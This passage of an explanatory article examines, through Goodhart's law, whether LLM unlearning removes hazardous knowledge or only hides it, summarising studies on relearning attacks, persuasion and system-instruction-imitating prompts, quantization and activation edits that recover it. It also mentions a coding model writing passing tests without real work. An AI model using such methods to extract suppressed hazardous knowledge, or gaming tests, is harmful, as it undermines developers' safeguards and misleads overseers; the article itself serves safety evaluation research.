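# Goodhart's law and removing knowledge from AI models: when a model that seems controllable is not

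## What Goodhart's law says about removing knowledge from a model

Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary economics, is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. It is also relevant to AI developers, who now regularly try to remove a piece of knowledge from a language model, such as how to make a virus more dangerous or a fact that is out of date, and then test whether it is gone. The developer wants a model without the knowledge, but the test score is only a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for that, because it measures whether the model gets the answers wrong.

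A developer might use a multiple-choice test with four options per question to check whether a treatment has removed a model's knowledge of hazardous biology. Before treatment, the model gets most of the questions right. Afterward, it gets about a quarter right, as expected from blind guessing, and the developer reports that the knowledge is gone. Then someone trains the model a little further on other questions from the same field, and its score returns to what it was before treatment.

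Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ran experiments of this kind on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The more effective treatments clearly lowered accuracy on the forbidden questions. They then trained the treated model on 628 questions with their answers and tested it on 157 others whose answers nobody could work out from the first 628. For knowledge from the model's original training, accuracy on the 157 rose to at least 88% of what the untreated model reached after the same extra training. The extra questions could not have taught the model those answers, so it must have kept most of them through the treatment.

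### How a model learns a fact and where the fact ends up

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that hold the model's knowledge. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and computes a loss at each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The training program repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The model learns facts as a by-product, because weights that encode, for example, the World Health Organization's founding in 1948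 predict text about the organisation slightly better than weights that don't.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Unlearning uses the same machinery after pretraining, with the aim of making the model lose chosen knowledge. A common method, gradient difference, needs a forget set (examples the model should lose) and a retain set (examples on which it should stay as good as before), and it minimises

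Loss = −Loss(forget) + α × Loss(retain).

The minus sign makes the forget set's text improbable. The second term protects everything else, and α sets the balance between the two. Without a retain set, the task would be trivial, because a model that produces gibberish also fails a test on hazardous biology. Both terms depend only on the model's output probabilities, so any change to the weights that moves those probabilities the right way satisfies the objective. In *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky made the general point that deep learning is by definition a process in which a measure is the target.

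A model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer has two main parts. Attention carries information from one token's position to another. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time and seems to do most of the factual recall. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the MLP as a kind of lookup table. The first half of the MLP compares the incoming signal with a set of patterns and produces a coefficient for each one. The second half holds a "value vector" for each pattern, and these vectors contain the facts. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient. So a fact can vanish from the output either because its value vector has changed or because the vector is intact but its coefficient has dropped to nearly zero.

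The lookup table is a simplification, but there is evidence for it. Kevin Meng and colleagues proposed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's name. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) traced knowledge about 100 entities and found that disabling MLPs weakened the path from name to answer more than disabling attention did. However, Peter Hase and colleagues showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that editing a layer can overwrite a fact even when tracing locates that fact in other layers. "Stored in the MLPs" is therefore a fair summary, as long as it isn't taken to mean that each fact has its own separate place.

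Who holds the weights also matters. A company runs a closed model on its own machines, so outsiders can only send prompts and read replies, but anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to make open models harder to retrain, therefore assumes an adversary who fine-tunes a downloaded model on the forbidden subject. Keeping knowledge out of the model's replies gives little protection against such an adversary if the knowledge is still in the weights.

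### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in 1975, after central banks had adopted certain monetary statistics as targets and seen their link to inflation break down. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities.

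Neither sentence explains why the collapse happens. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished four mechanisms in the essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more carefully. In the paper's notation, G is the true goal and M is the metric that stands in for it.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form, and nobody can avoid it entirely. If M = G + noise, picking the option with the highest M tends to select for both a high G and lucky noise. If G and the noise follow normal distributions of equal spread, half of any excess in M is noise on average. A developer who makes thirty versions of an unlearned model and keeps the one with the lowest test score has partly selected a version that happened to do badly on those questions. The effect is large enough to matter. Deeb and Roger estimate that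 their accuracies, which rest on two runs with 157 test questions each, are uncertain by up to 5.5 percentage points.

The extremal variant concerns values of M far outside the range where its link to G was observed. Kaleem (2026) gives an example in *Compared to What?*. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people and then applied unlearning to 48 of those people. A version of GPT-2 that had never learned about them gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, or about one in 8,000. The versions treated with a standard unlearning method gave it −33 and −36, which is less than one in a hundred trillion. A lower probability indicates less knowledge only up to a point, and one far beyond that point indicates that knowledge remains, because nothing would lead a model that had never heard of these people to rate their true birthplace below the other cities.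 Part of the drop was general damage, since the method also lowered the probability of the answers for people whom none of the models had learned about, but the drop for the 48 was larger.

The severity of the regressional and extremal effects depends on how the errors are distributed. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimising a proxy stays useful when extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation becomes pointless and then harmful.

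In adversarial Goodhart, a second party with its own aims breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A contractor whose fee depends on the test score might train the model to fail only the questions on that test.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone intervenes on a metric, or on something that affects it, and so changes how the metric relates to the goal. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that tall people are good at basketball, and takes up basketball. The equivalent in knowledge removal is training that stops a model from retrieving a fact without removing the fact from the model.

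*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant, argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional effect is not what the original law was about. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart discussed. These objections hardly matter here, because the labels are useful for separating four mechanisms that call for different remedies. For example, more test questions help with noise but not with a fact that the model holds but no longer retrieves.

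### Why the causal variant fits best

Ordinarily, a question triggers retrieval of knowledge held in the model's weights, retrieval shifts the probabilities of possible answers, and those probabilities determine the answer that is scored. The test score is therefore informative about untreated models. If a developer took a hundred of them and picked out those that failed a virology test, most of those picked would hold little knowledge of virology. Garrabrant identifies the causal variant of Goodhart's law by checking whether the problem disappears when one only selects cases that have the desired score, instead of acting to produce it.

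Unlearning acts to bring the score about. Manheim and Garrabrant have a name for the case in which somebody fixes a variable X that lies on the path from goal to metric: "intermediary intervention". From then on the goal and the metric are independent of each other, and the goal need not have moved at all. Put retrieval in the place of X and one has a fair description of an unlearned model that fails its test with the knowledge still in its weights. (Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart. This seems to be one. Another, from *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), is a coding model that writes passing tests without the development work that normally makes tests a sign of correct code.)

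Hong and colleagues tested which parts of a model unlearning disrupts. They took two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, and applied unlearning to ten familiar concepts per model, following other researchers' earlier attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter. Then they restored pieces of the original model one kind at a time and measured how far the original outputs returned, on a scale where 1 means full recovery. Restoring the value vectors, where the facts are supposedly stored, recovered less than 0.001. Restoring the MLP coefficients of just the last two or three layers recovered 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention together recovered over 0.9. The treated model's own value vectors therefore still worked once the original retrieval signal reached them. The 0.8 is limited evidence for this, because coefficients copied from the original model bring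 some of that model's computation with them. Still, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) provides similar evidence from a model's internal signals. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the signals of an unlearned model stayed almost identical to those from before the treatment, and they diverged sharply only near the output. The pattern also appears in image classifiers. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods for these models and could restore the supposedly deleted information after most of them.

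The reason training does this is less certain. Hong and colleagues guess that adjusting the coefficients changes outputs faster than rewriting the facts does.

Training can also erode information instead of just hiding it. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies a network small enough to inspect completely, in which an encoder compresses 16 features into 4 numbers and a decoder reconstructs the features from them. The researchers trained the network to stop reporting one feature, B, and measured what was left using AUROC, the probability that the output is higher for a random input containing B than for a random input without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With the encoder frozen, the trained network scored 0.505, but restoring a single number, the bias on B's output, raised the score to 0.815. When the encoder could change as fast as the decoder, the same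 repair didn't help (0.501), and a simple classifier reading the 4 numbers could barely detect B, although more flexible classifiers still found traces. The result suggests that whether training hides information or erodes it depends a lot on how deep into the network the training reaches, though a toy network can't settle what happens in a model with billions of weights.

### Suppression, removal and controllability

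Knowledge is suppressed when it no longer shows in a model's outputs but someone can still recover it from the weights. It is removed when the weights no longer carry the information, so that only teaching it again can bring it back. As Deeb and Roger put it, if the fact had been different, the weights after unlearning would not predictably differ. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a middle level, at which the knowledge is weaker but not gone, and ties each level to an attacker. Suppression can hold against people who only send ordinary prompts, but only removal holds against people who have the weights.

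Outputs alone cannot be used to tell whether knowledge has been removed or only hidden, as Kaleem's experiment shows. He made some of his models by unlearning with the lower layers frozen, which guarantees that whatever those layers encoded about the 48 people is still there. He then compared these models with one that had never learned the facts. The accuracy of their answers barely distinguished the two kinds, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55. A relearning test, which fine-tunes a treated model and measures how fast or how fully the lost knowledge returns, did better. After fine-tuning on half of the forgotten people, the gain on the other half separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.80. The test is still far from a perfect detector, and both models are tiny by current standards.

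Fast relearning may not prove that a model's knowledge was only suppressed. A commenter on Fabien Roger's essay *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024) imagined cutting everything about Harry Potter out of a model with a magical scalpel. The cut might leave a hole of exactly the right shape, and the model might then recover the missing facts from a little related text. Roger replied that if light fine-tuning can bring the facts back, an attacker can do the same, so the developer has gained little safety whether the facts were removed or only suppressed.

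Removal may also be unnecessary. Deeb and Roger grant that safety may require only that the knowledge be hard enough to extract. But they worry that nobody can reliably measure how hard extraction is, since one attack's failure is little evidence that the next will fail.

Developers ultimately want controllability, which means that they can set what a model will and will not do, and the setting holds under new prompts, further training and compression (shrinking the model so that it takes fewer resources to run). A model whose knowledge is only suppressed appears controllable as long as conditions resemble the test. The developer's next round of fine-tuning may be enough to change those conditions, even without an attacker.

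### Two ways a low score can mislead

The first way is the one described so far, in which the model still has the knowledge but the score no longer reflects it. More thorough removal would fix this.

The second is that the knowledge really is gone, but the behaviour persists because it never depended on that knowledge alone. The score is then accurate about the tested facts but misleading about what the developer cares about. Roger's essay describes several ways this can happen. A capable model may work out the missing information from what it still knows, or a user may paste it into the prompt. The harmful use may also draw on knowledge that the developer meant to keep. For example, a model that helps students with hacking competitions also has the knowledge to help a criminal break into a network, and no deletion of facts will separate the two uses. Roger expects rediscovery and learning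 from the prompt to matter more as models improve. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", observes that even the ideal method, retraining from scratch without the unwanted data, may produce a model with much the same outputs if the information survives elsewhere in the remaining text.

Deeper removal does not fix this second problem, and a developer who mistakes it for the first will keep trying to solve the wrong problem. Which of the two occurs depends a good deal on how deeply the developer intervenes. The cases are ordered roughly by that depth, from training that adjusts a finished model to pretraining on data that excludes the unwanted text entirely.

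## Unlearning hazardous facts and testing whether they are gone

The shallowest intervention leaves pretraining unchanged and adjusts the finished model. Much of the research on removing dangerous knowledge this way relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry.

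Li and colleagues screened the questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark to avoid publishing instructions for building a weapon, and kept only those about closely related knowledge. They assume that a model that fails on these questions would also be of little help with a weapon. WMDP is therefore a proxy even before anyone optimises against it, as its name indicates. It also became a target immediately, because the same paper introduced RMU, a method for lowering a model's score on it.

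### Gradient difference and RMU

The weakness of gradient difference is that training tries to raise the loss on the forget set, and that loss has no upper limit. Lowering a token's probability from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the loss from 4.6 to 13.8, and lowering it to one in a trillion raises the loss to 27.6. The objective keeps improving long after the model has stopped giving right answers, and only the retain term and the developer's decision to stop limit the damage.

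RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) works on the model's internal signals instead of its output. At any layer, the model represents each token as an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that it passes on to the next layer. The developer picks a layer, draws a random direction u, and minimises

Loss = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖².

Here h is the activation in the model being modified, h₀ is the activation in a frozen copy of the original, and c sets how far along u the target lies. The double bars denote distance. The first term shrinks as the activations for all hazardous text approach a single meaningless point. The second shrinks as the activations for ordinary text approach their values in the original model. Later layers then receive noise for text about virology and a normal signal for text about cooking.

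Because a distance can't fall below zero, RMU's training has a natural place to stop. The difference shows in measurements on Llama 3.1 8B by Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. Converted into loss per token, gradient difference added roughly 166 on hazardous text and between 4 and 5 on ordinary encyclopedia text, which is enough to wreck the model. RMU added about 9 on hazardous text and next to nothing on the encyclopedia. (Much depends on tuning. Other researchers have run gradient difference more gently and ended up with models that still worked.)

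Like gradient difference, RMU can reach its objective without changing any stored facts, because the model only has to learn to recognise hazardous text and scramble its activations whenever that text appears. Determining whether this happens requires experiments other than measuring a WMDP score.

### Deeb and Roger's criterion

Deeb and Roger also state their definition of removal mathematically. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine many copies of the world, half with one founding year and half with the other, and a model that developers pretrain in each. Call the true answer Y, the weights after pretraining θ, and the weights after unlearning U(θ). The treatment has removed the fact if and only if

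I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In this example it lies between 0 and 1. At 0, someone with the treated weights could guess the founding year no better than by a coin toss, however they inspected the weights. At 1, they could always tell which world the model came from. The definition only suits facts that nobody can guess, since general knowledge of history already rules out a founding date a million years ago.

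Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, because that would take a great many pretraining runs on counterfactual text. So Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that are independent, meaning that knowing all but one of them gives no practical help with the last. They apply unlearning to the whole collection, then divide it at random into a part T, which the attacker gets to see, and a part V, which the attacker doesn't. The attacker has the treated weights and T, and tries to answer questions on V. In symbols, a developer should look for the treatment U that minimises

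max over attacks of E[Accuracy on V after Attack(U(θ), T)].

A good treatment has to withstand the best attack anyone could devise, but Deeb and Roger tried essentially one, fine-tuning the treated model on T. If accuracy on V is then high, the weights must have held the information. If it is low, the information may still be there, because some other attack might have recovered it. For example, Deeb and Roger note that if a model hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on T might leave V hidden.

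### The experiment

The researchers assembled four sets of facts. Years pairs events of the twentieth century with their dates, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975. MMLU is a general knowledge test covering dozens of subjects, which the researchers sorted into ten groups with little in common, so that T and V came from different fields. WMDP-Deduped is a filtered version of the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP. The original contains near-duplicates and families of puzzle questions that follow one template, and training on one member of a family would help with the rest, so the researchers cut its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785. Random Birthdays consists of made-up names with made-up birth years, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

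They used plain statements of the facts for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that a method couldn't succeed just by impairing the model's answers in one format. They tried gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on statements of the wrong answers, and set the strength of each so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep. Then they retrained on T at six learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for up to six passes through the data, and kept the best score on V.

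Keeping the best of so many scores slightly overstates the attack's success, because the best score will be partly due to luck. But Deeb and Roger chose the untreated model's comparison score with the same kind of search, so most of the overstatement should cancel when one score is divided by the other.

Recovery was at least 88% for every treatment on all three sets of facts from pretraining. The retain term might have weakened the treatments, so Deeb and Roger tested a stronger version of RMU on Years. They turned it up until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25% and the model was useless, but retraining still brought back most of the dates. They also retrained a model that other researchers had treated with RepNoise, a method meant to make fine-tuning on harmful material difficult. After a longer search over learning rates and numbers of passes, they got it to do as well on V as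 the original model did after fine-tuning.

### How to read a recovery rate

The 88% is what Deeb and Roger call the recovery rate:

Recovery rate = accuracy on V of the treated model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

Dividing by the retrained original's score makes sense, because practice with the question format can raise any model's score. But on four-choice questions, even a model that knows nothing would have a recovery rate above zero. If the original gets 70% after retraining, a treated model that gets 62% has a recovery rate of 62/70, or 0.89. A model that only guessed would get 25%, and its recovery rate would be 25/70, or 0.36.

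Subtracting the guessing level from both accuracies corrects the recovery rate for guessing: (62 − 25)/(70 − 25) = 0.82. The correction is small when the rate is high. With an original accuracy of 70%, a rate of 0.88 becomes 0.81. It matters more at lower rates. If the treated model reached only 30%, the uncorrected rate would be 0.43, which could be read as nearly half the knowledge surviving, but the corrected rate would be 0.11. Sampling error also affects the result. If the treated model's 62% is uncertain by the 5.5 points that Deeb and Roger estimate for their accuracies, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.94. Even the low end means that most of the knowledge came back, but the range is too wide to rank two treatments that differ by a few points.

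### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

On the birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. An untreated model's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the treated models must have scored under 35% on V. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached 31.2% at best after the same retraining on T, so the models treated with those two methods did only slightly better than one that had never learned the facts. RMU failed here as well, with a high recovery rate.

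Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially and that such changes are easy to reverse. They offer this as a guess based on one dataset. In an early version of that dataset, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and the result for gradient difference and wrong answers reversed.

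Some independent evidence supports the guess. Ataee and Triantafillou measured how strongly each weight in a model affects its predictions on a given kind of text, before and after unlearning. Most treatments hardly changed these sensitivities on the Llama and Zephyr models when the target was a set of invented biographies learned in fine-tuning, but many changed them a lot when the target was the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. This fits the idea that a recent, shallow addition is easy to undo, while knowledge from pretraining is spread through the network and mixed up with everything else the model learned from the same text.

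Invented facts make the cleanest test material because researchers can be certain that the model learned them only from the fine-tuning data. But they may also be the easiest to remove, so a method that works on them can fail on the knowledge that developers worry about.

### More methods, and a score for the damage

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods in 2024. Ataee and Triantafillou compared twelve, including newer ones. Their evaluation framework, TRIAGE, includes the hazardous material, some unrelated text, and material from the same field that the model should keep. Most earlier tests lacked this last control. For WMDP, it consisted of the virology, college biology and computer security questions in MMLU.

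RMU cut accuracy on the hazardous questions by 48% of its original value, and on neighbouring subjects by 28%. Adaptive-RMU, a later variant, cut them by 54% and 49%. A developer who looked only at WMDP and general text would have called Adaptive-RMU a success and missed the loss of accuracy in neighbouring subjects, which a biology student using the model would have noticed.

Ataee and Triantafillou then gave eleven of the treated Llama 3.1 8B models a fixed, modest amount of relearning. Among the treatments that had left the model in working order, those that had looked best beforehand were followed by the largest recoveries in accuracy, 30 percentage points for Adaptive-RMU and 27 for RMU. This is partly because a model that has lost little accuracy has little to regain. Several other treatments reduced the model to guessing, around 25%, which the paper reports as a relative drop of 55%,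 so the untreated model must have scored about 55%. By that rough calculation, RMU had lowered accuracy by about 27 points and Adaptive-RMU by about 30, so relearning restored practically all the accuracy that these two treatments had removed.

Three of the eleven treatments lowered the hazardous score to chance or near it, and relearning then raised it by at most 1.2 points. These were gradient difference, plain gradient ascent (the same method without the retain term) and a method called LoKU+FILA. Judged by a relearning test alone, they would be the most durable treatments in the study, but they had also ruined the model, whose accuracy on general subjects had collapsed. Someone who used a relearning test as a target without also checking general ability could pass it by breaking the model.

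### Recovery by prompts alone

Everything described so far requires access to the model's weights. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, describes a study that needed only prompts. Microsoft Research publicised the study on 30 November 2026 in a post by Hughes (2026), *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*.

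They used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions about each, and fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on all of them. They then applied four unlearning methods to the 40 questions about two of the authors. TOFU's standard measure of success, forget quality, is how closely the treated model's behaviour on those questions resembles that of a model never trained on the two authors. Three of the methods scored between 0.92 and 1.00, and RMU scored lowest, at 0.77.

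A second language model then wrote prompts to extract the information and revised the ones that failed. The prompts assigned the treated model a role, invoked authority, imitated system instructions, rephrased the question, or supplied the start of an answer for it to complete. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. The attacks succeeded in 73% to 84% of cases, depending on the unlearning method, and the rate was highest for RMU. The untreated model leaked in 87.5% of cases.

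A method called SimNPO had a forget quality of 0.999 but a leak rate of 75%, and both figures deserve some suspicion. Forget quality comes from a statistical test of whether two sets of results differ, and with 40 questions such a test can easily miss a real difference. The leak rate is also uncertain. When a person checked ten of the replies without seeing the automatic judge's verdicts, the two agreed on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak. The paper's showcase example is the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which the treated model correctly gave as Kuwait City, but a model that had never heard of him might well guess the same from his name. Without the leak rate of a model that never learned about the two authors, one can't tell how much of the 73% to 84% is memory and how much is guesses that the judge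 counted as leaks.

Multiple-choice prompts were the least effective, at 45% to 70%, although WMDP uses that format to test hazardous knowledge. When Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven other languages, with no attempt at persuasion, only 3% of the replies leaked. They scored those replies by word overlap instead of with the judge, so the 3% isn't directly comparable with the multiple-choice figures, but translation alone evidently extracted little.

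Even without persuasion, a user may get a model to use a forbidden fact by asking an ordinary question that depends on the fact but doesn't ask for it. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built such questions from chains of facts. For example, after unlearning that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, a model might fail to name the country but still say correctly that he held citizenship in Europe. The questions have six logical structures, including simple chaining, ruling out all but one of several candidates, and reasoning backwards from a consequence that turned out false.

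The results on three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters vary a great deal with the structure of the question. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains a model to give the forbidden answers a lower probability than the original model did. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it cut accuracy by 72% on direct questions, 61% on simple chains, 31% on questions that work by elimination, and 27% on backward reasoning. For one method, accuracy on backward reasoning went up after unlearning. A language model wrote and checked the questions, so some may contain shortcuts that let a model answer without the missing fact. Even so, the 72% drop on direct questions is a poor guide to what the model can still work out.

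### Recovery with no adversary at all

A developer may also undo the unlearning by accident when quantizing the model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. People who run large models do this routinely. At four bits per weight, only 16 values are available, and the software rounds each weight to the nearest one.

Quantization, which rounds a model's weights to a coarser set of values, can undo unlearning. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues described this effect in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). Suppose the available values lie 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.32 rounds to 0.3, and if unlearning has moved it to 0.34, it still rounds to 0.3, so the change disappears. Unlearning methods have to preserve the model's other abilities, and the retain term that does this keeps the changes to the weights small, often smaller than the rounding step,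 which is why rounding can erase them.

Qian and colleagues quantized their own treated models. The table shows the share of direct questions that a model got wrong after treatment but answered correctly again after quantization.

| Unlearning method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 86% | 80% | 78% |
| NPO | 82% | 82% | 87% |
| Task vector (subtracts the weight change that learning the material causes) | 39% | 66% | 57% |
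| RMU | 59% | 28% | 18% |
| Attention shifting (weakens attention to key words) | 56% | 79% | 0% |
| PALU (evens out the probabilities at the start of an answer) | 4% | 51% | 0% |

With gradient ascent and NPO, about four fifths or more of the removed knowledge came back on every model. The low figures for other methods need careful interpretation. On the Llama model, PALU held up well under all three recovery methods that Qian and colleagues tried, but it also halved the model's score on a set of reasoning tasks. A method that resists quantization on one model, as attention shifting does on the largest, can also fail badly on another.

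This may be the most damaging of these results for controllability, because quantization is routine. A company could carefully test its unlearned model, pass it, quantize it for release, and ship something close to the model it had before unlearning.

### Does relearning reveal knowledge or teach it again?

If someone tests whether a model still knows virology by fine-tuning it on virology, the fine-tuning itself may teach the model virology. Earlier relearning tests had this problem because they retrained the model on the forget set itself and measured how quickly its score recovered. Nobody knew how quick a recovery had to be to show that the model had kept the knowledge.

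Deeb and Roger's answer is to divide the facts into T and V, and the birthdays test this most cleanly. Retraining raised the accuracy of a model that had never seen the birthdays from 25% to at most 31%, so it taught the model very little about V. Retraining also failed to recover the birthdays after gradient difference, which shows that the attack can fail on a treated model. If retraining simply made models better at everything, it would have raised accuracy there too.

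The same check isn't available for real knowledge. Nobody has a Llama 3 that never read about the twentieth century, so nobody can measure how well such a model would do on Years after seeing 628 other dates. Researchers can build an oracle model, trained from the start without the unwanted data, only at much smaller scale. Some of the 88% could be educated guessing from general knowledge that the treatment rightly left alone, but this seems unlikely to account for most of it, given how close the treated models came to the originals.

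Retraining on T can recover hidden facts even when the model has not learned a blanket reluctance to discuss a subject, which a few examples would lift. Deeb and Roger showed this with a model that hid some birthdays while still giving others. They first trained only the earlier half of its layers on the birthdays, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and applied unlearning to some of the names, with other names as the retain set. The facts therefore remained in the earlier layers. Accuracy on the forgotten names fell to 35%, against 82% on the others, and retraining on T quickly brought the rest of the forgotten names back to 83%.

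TRIAGE offers another control, probably by accident. Three of its twelve methods barely changed the model, so those models began relearning with their hazardous knowledge intact. The same training that raised RMU's score by 27 points raised theirs by less than one. These models had answered only a little over half of the questions correctly, so their scores could have risen much further if the training taught virology and hacking from scratch. Their small gain suggests that RMU's improvement came from knowledge the model still had.

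Recovery methods that teach the model nothing avoid the objection. Quantization, for example, only rounds the model's weights, and rounding can't supply a fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working at Anthropic, examined the internals of public models that other researchers had modified to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网) gives some of the figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). On the ordinary test, where models choose A, B, C or D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. By that measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the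 questions they had got right before unlearning.

According to 凤凰网, unlearning hid the models' knowledge in two main ways. Some models had learned to scramble their internal computation on text about hacking, which is close to what RMU's loss function rewards. The treatments that looked most successful on the ordinary test were of this type. Other models, including those treated with gradient ascent and NPO, seemed to compute the answer most of the way and then suppress it shortly before the output. For two further methods, the researchers found a single direction in which unlearning had shifted the model's activations on hacking questions. Subtracting this shift raised the share of right answers ranked first from between 32% and 47% to between 72% and 84%. The shift was the same for every question, so subtracting it could not have supplied the answers to hundreds of them.

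The objection does have force against soft token attacks, which feed the model strings of numbers in place of words. A program adjusts the numbers until the model produces the answer the attacker is looking for. The attacker has to know the answer already, and the program could encode it in the numbers. An attack can show that knowledge was in the weights only if the attack could not have supplied it. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the conclusion in its title.

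A relearning test can also make hazardous facts seem gone when they are not. The collapsed models in TRIAGE gained almost nothing from a little further training, but a model that can no longer produce sensible text may be unable to learn from any training, even if the old facts survive in its weights. Its failure to recover is therefore poor evidence that the facts were removed, or that a little training can't teach them afresh. A relearning test needs a model that can still learn. One simple check is to teach the treated model some harmless new facts with the same amount of training and see whether it learns them as fast as the original does.

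## Training a model to imitate one that never learned

Deeb and Roger had no oracle model, one that never saw the unwanted material, to compare their treated models with. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used models small enough that they could pretrain both an oracle and an ordinary model that did see the material. This let them test an ideal case, in which the treated model behaves almost exactly like the oracle.

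### The oracle-matching experiment

In the language setting, the researchers wanted to keep English and remove Korean. They trained a 100-million-parameter model, built like a small version of Google's Gemma 2, on a billion tokens of each language. The oracle had the same architecture but trained only on the English. In the arithmetic setting, they wanted to keep addition and subtraction and remove multiplication and division. These models had 300 million parameters. The ordinary model trained on all four operations mixed with English text. For the oracle, the researchers replaced the multiplication and division problems with more English.

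They then trained the ordinary model to reproduce the oracle's outputs. This is distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. At every position in a text, the teacher gives each possible next token v a probability p(v), and the student gives it q(v). Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) ÷ q(v)),

which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The training text included the material to lose as well as the material to keep, so the student had to match the oracle's poor predictions of Korean along with its good predictions of English. A second student, with random weights and no earlier training, went through the same process. For both students the divergence fell close to zero.

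No developer could use this as an unlearning method, since anyone who had an oracle would release it instead. But it gives unlearning the best possible target.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both students and the oracle on the forget set for 500 steps (about 8 million tokens of Korean in the language setting). They tried ten learning rates and, at each point in training, used the result from whichever rate had brought back the most forbidden material. In both settings, the student that started as the ordinary model learned this material much faster than the oracle, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle.

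The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, and differed only in their starting weights, so the first student's advantage in relearning must have come from what remained in its weights. All three models received the same fine-tuning, so the usual objection to relearning tests, that the fine-tuning itself teaches the material, doesn't explain the gap.

More test questions, or questions in other formats, would hardly have helped here, because the behaviour was already almost perfect and still didn't reveal which of the two students had a network full of Korean. (A near-zero average leaves room for a few unusual inputs on which the first student differs from the oracle, and a determined attacker might find them. An average score wouldn't.)

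### Why outputs can change while the weights hardly do

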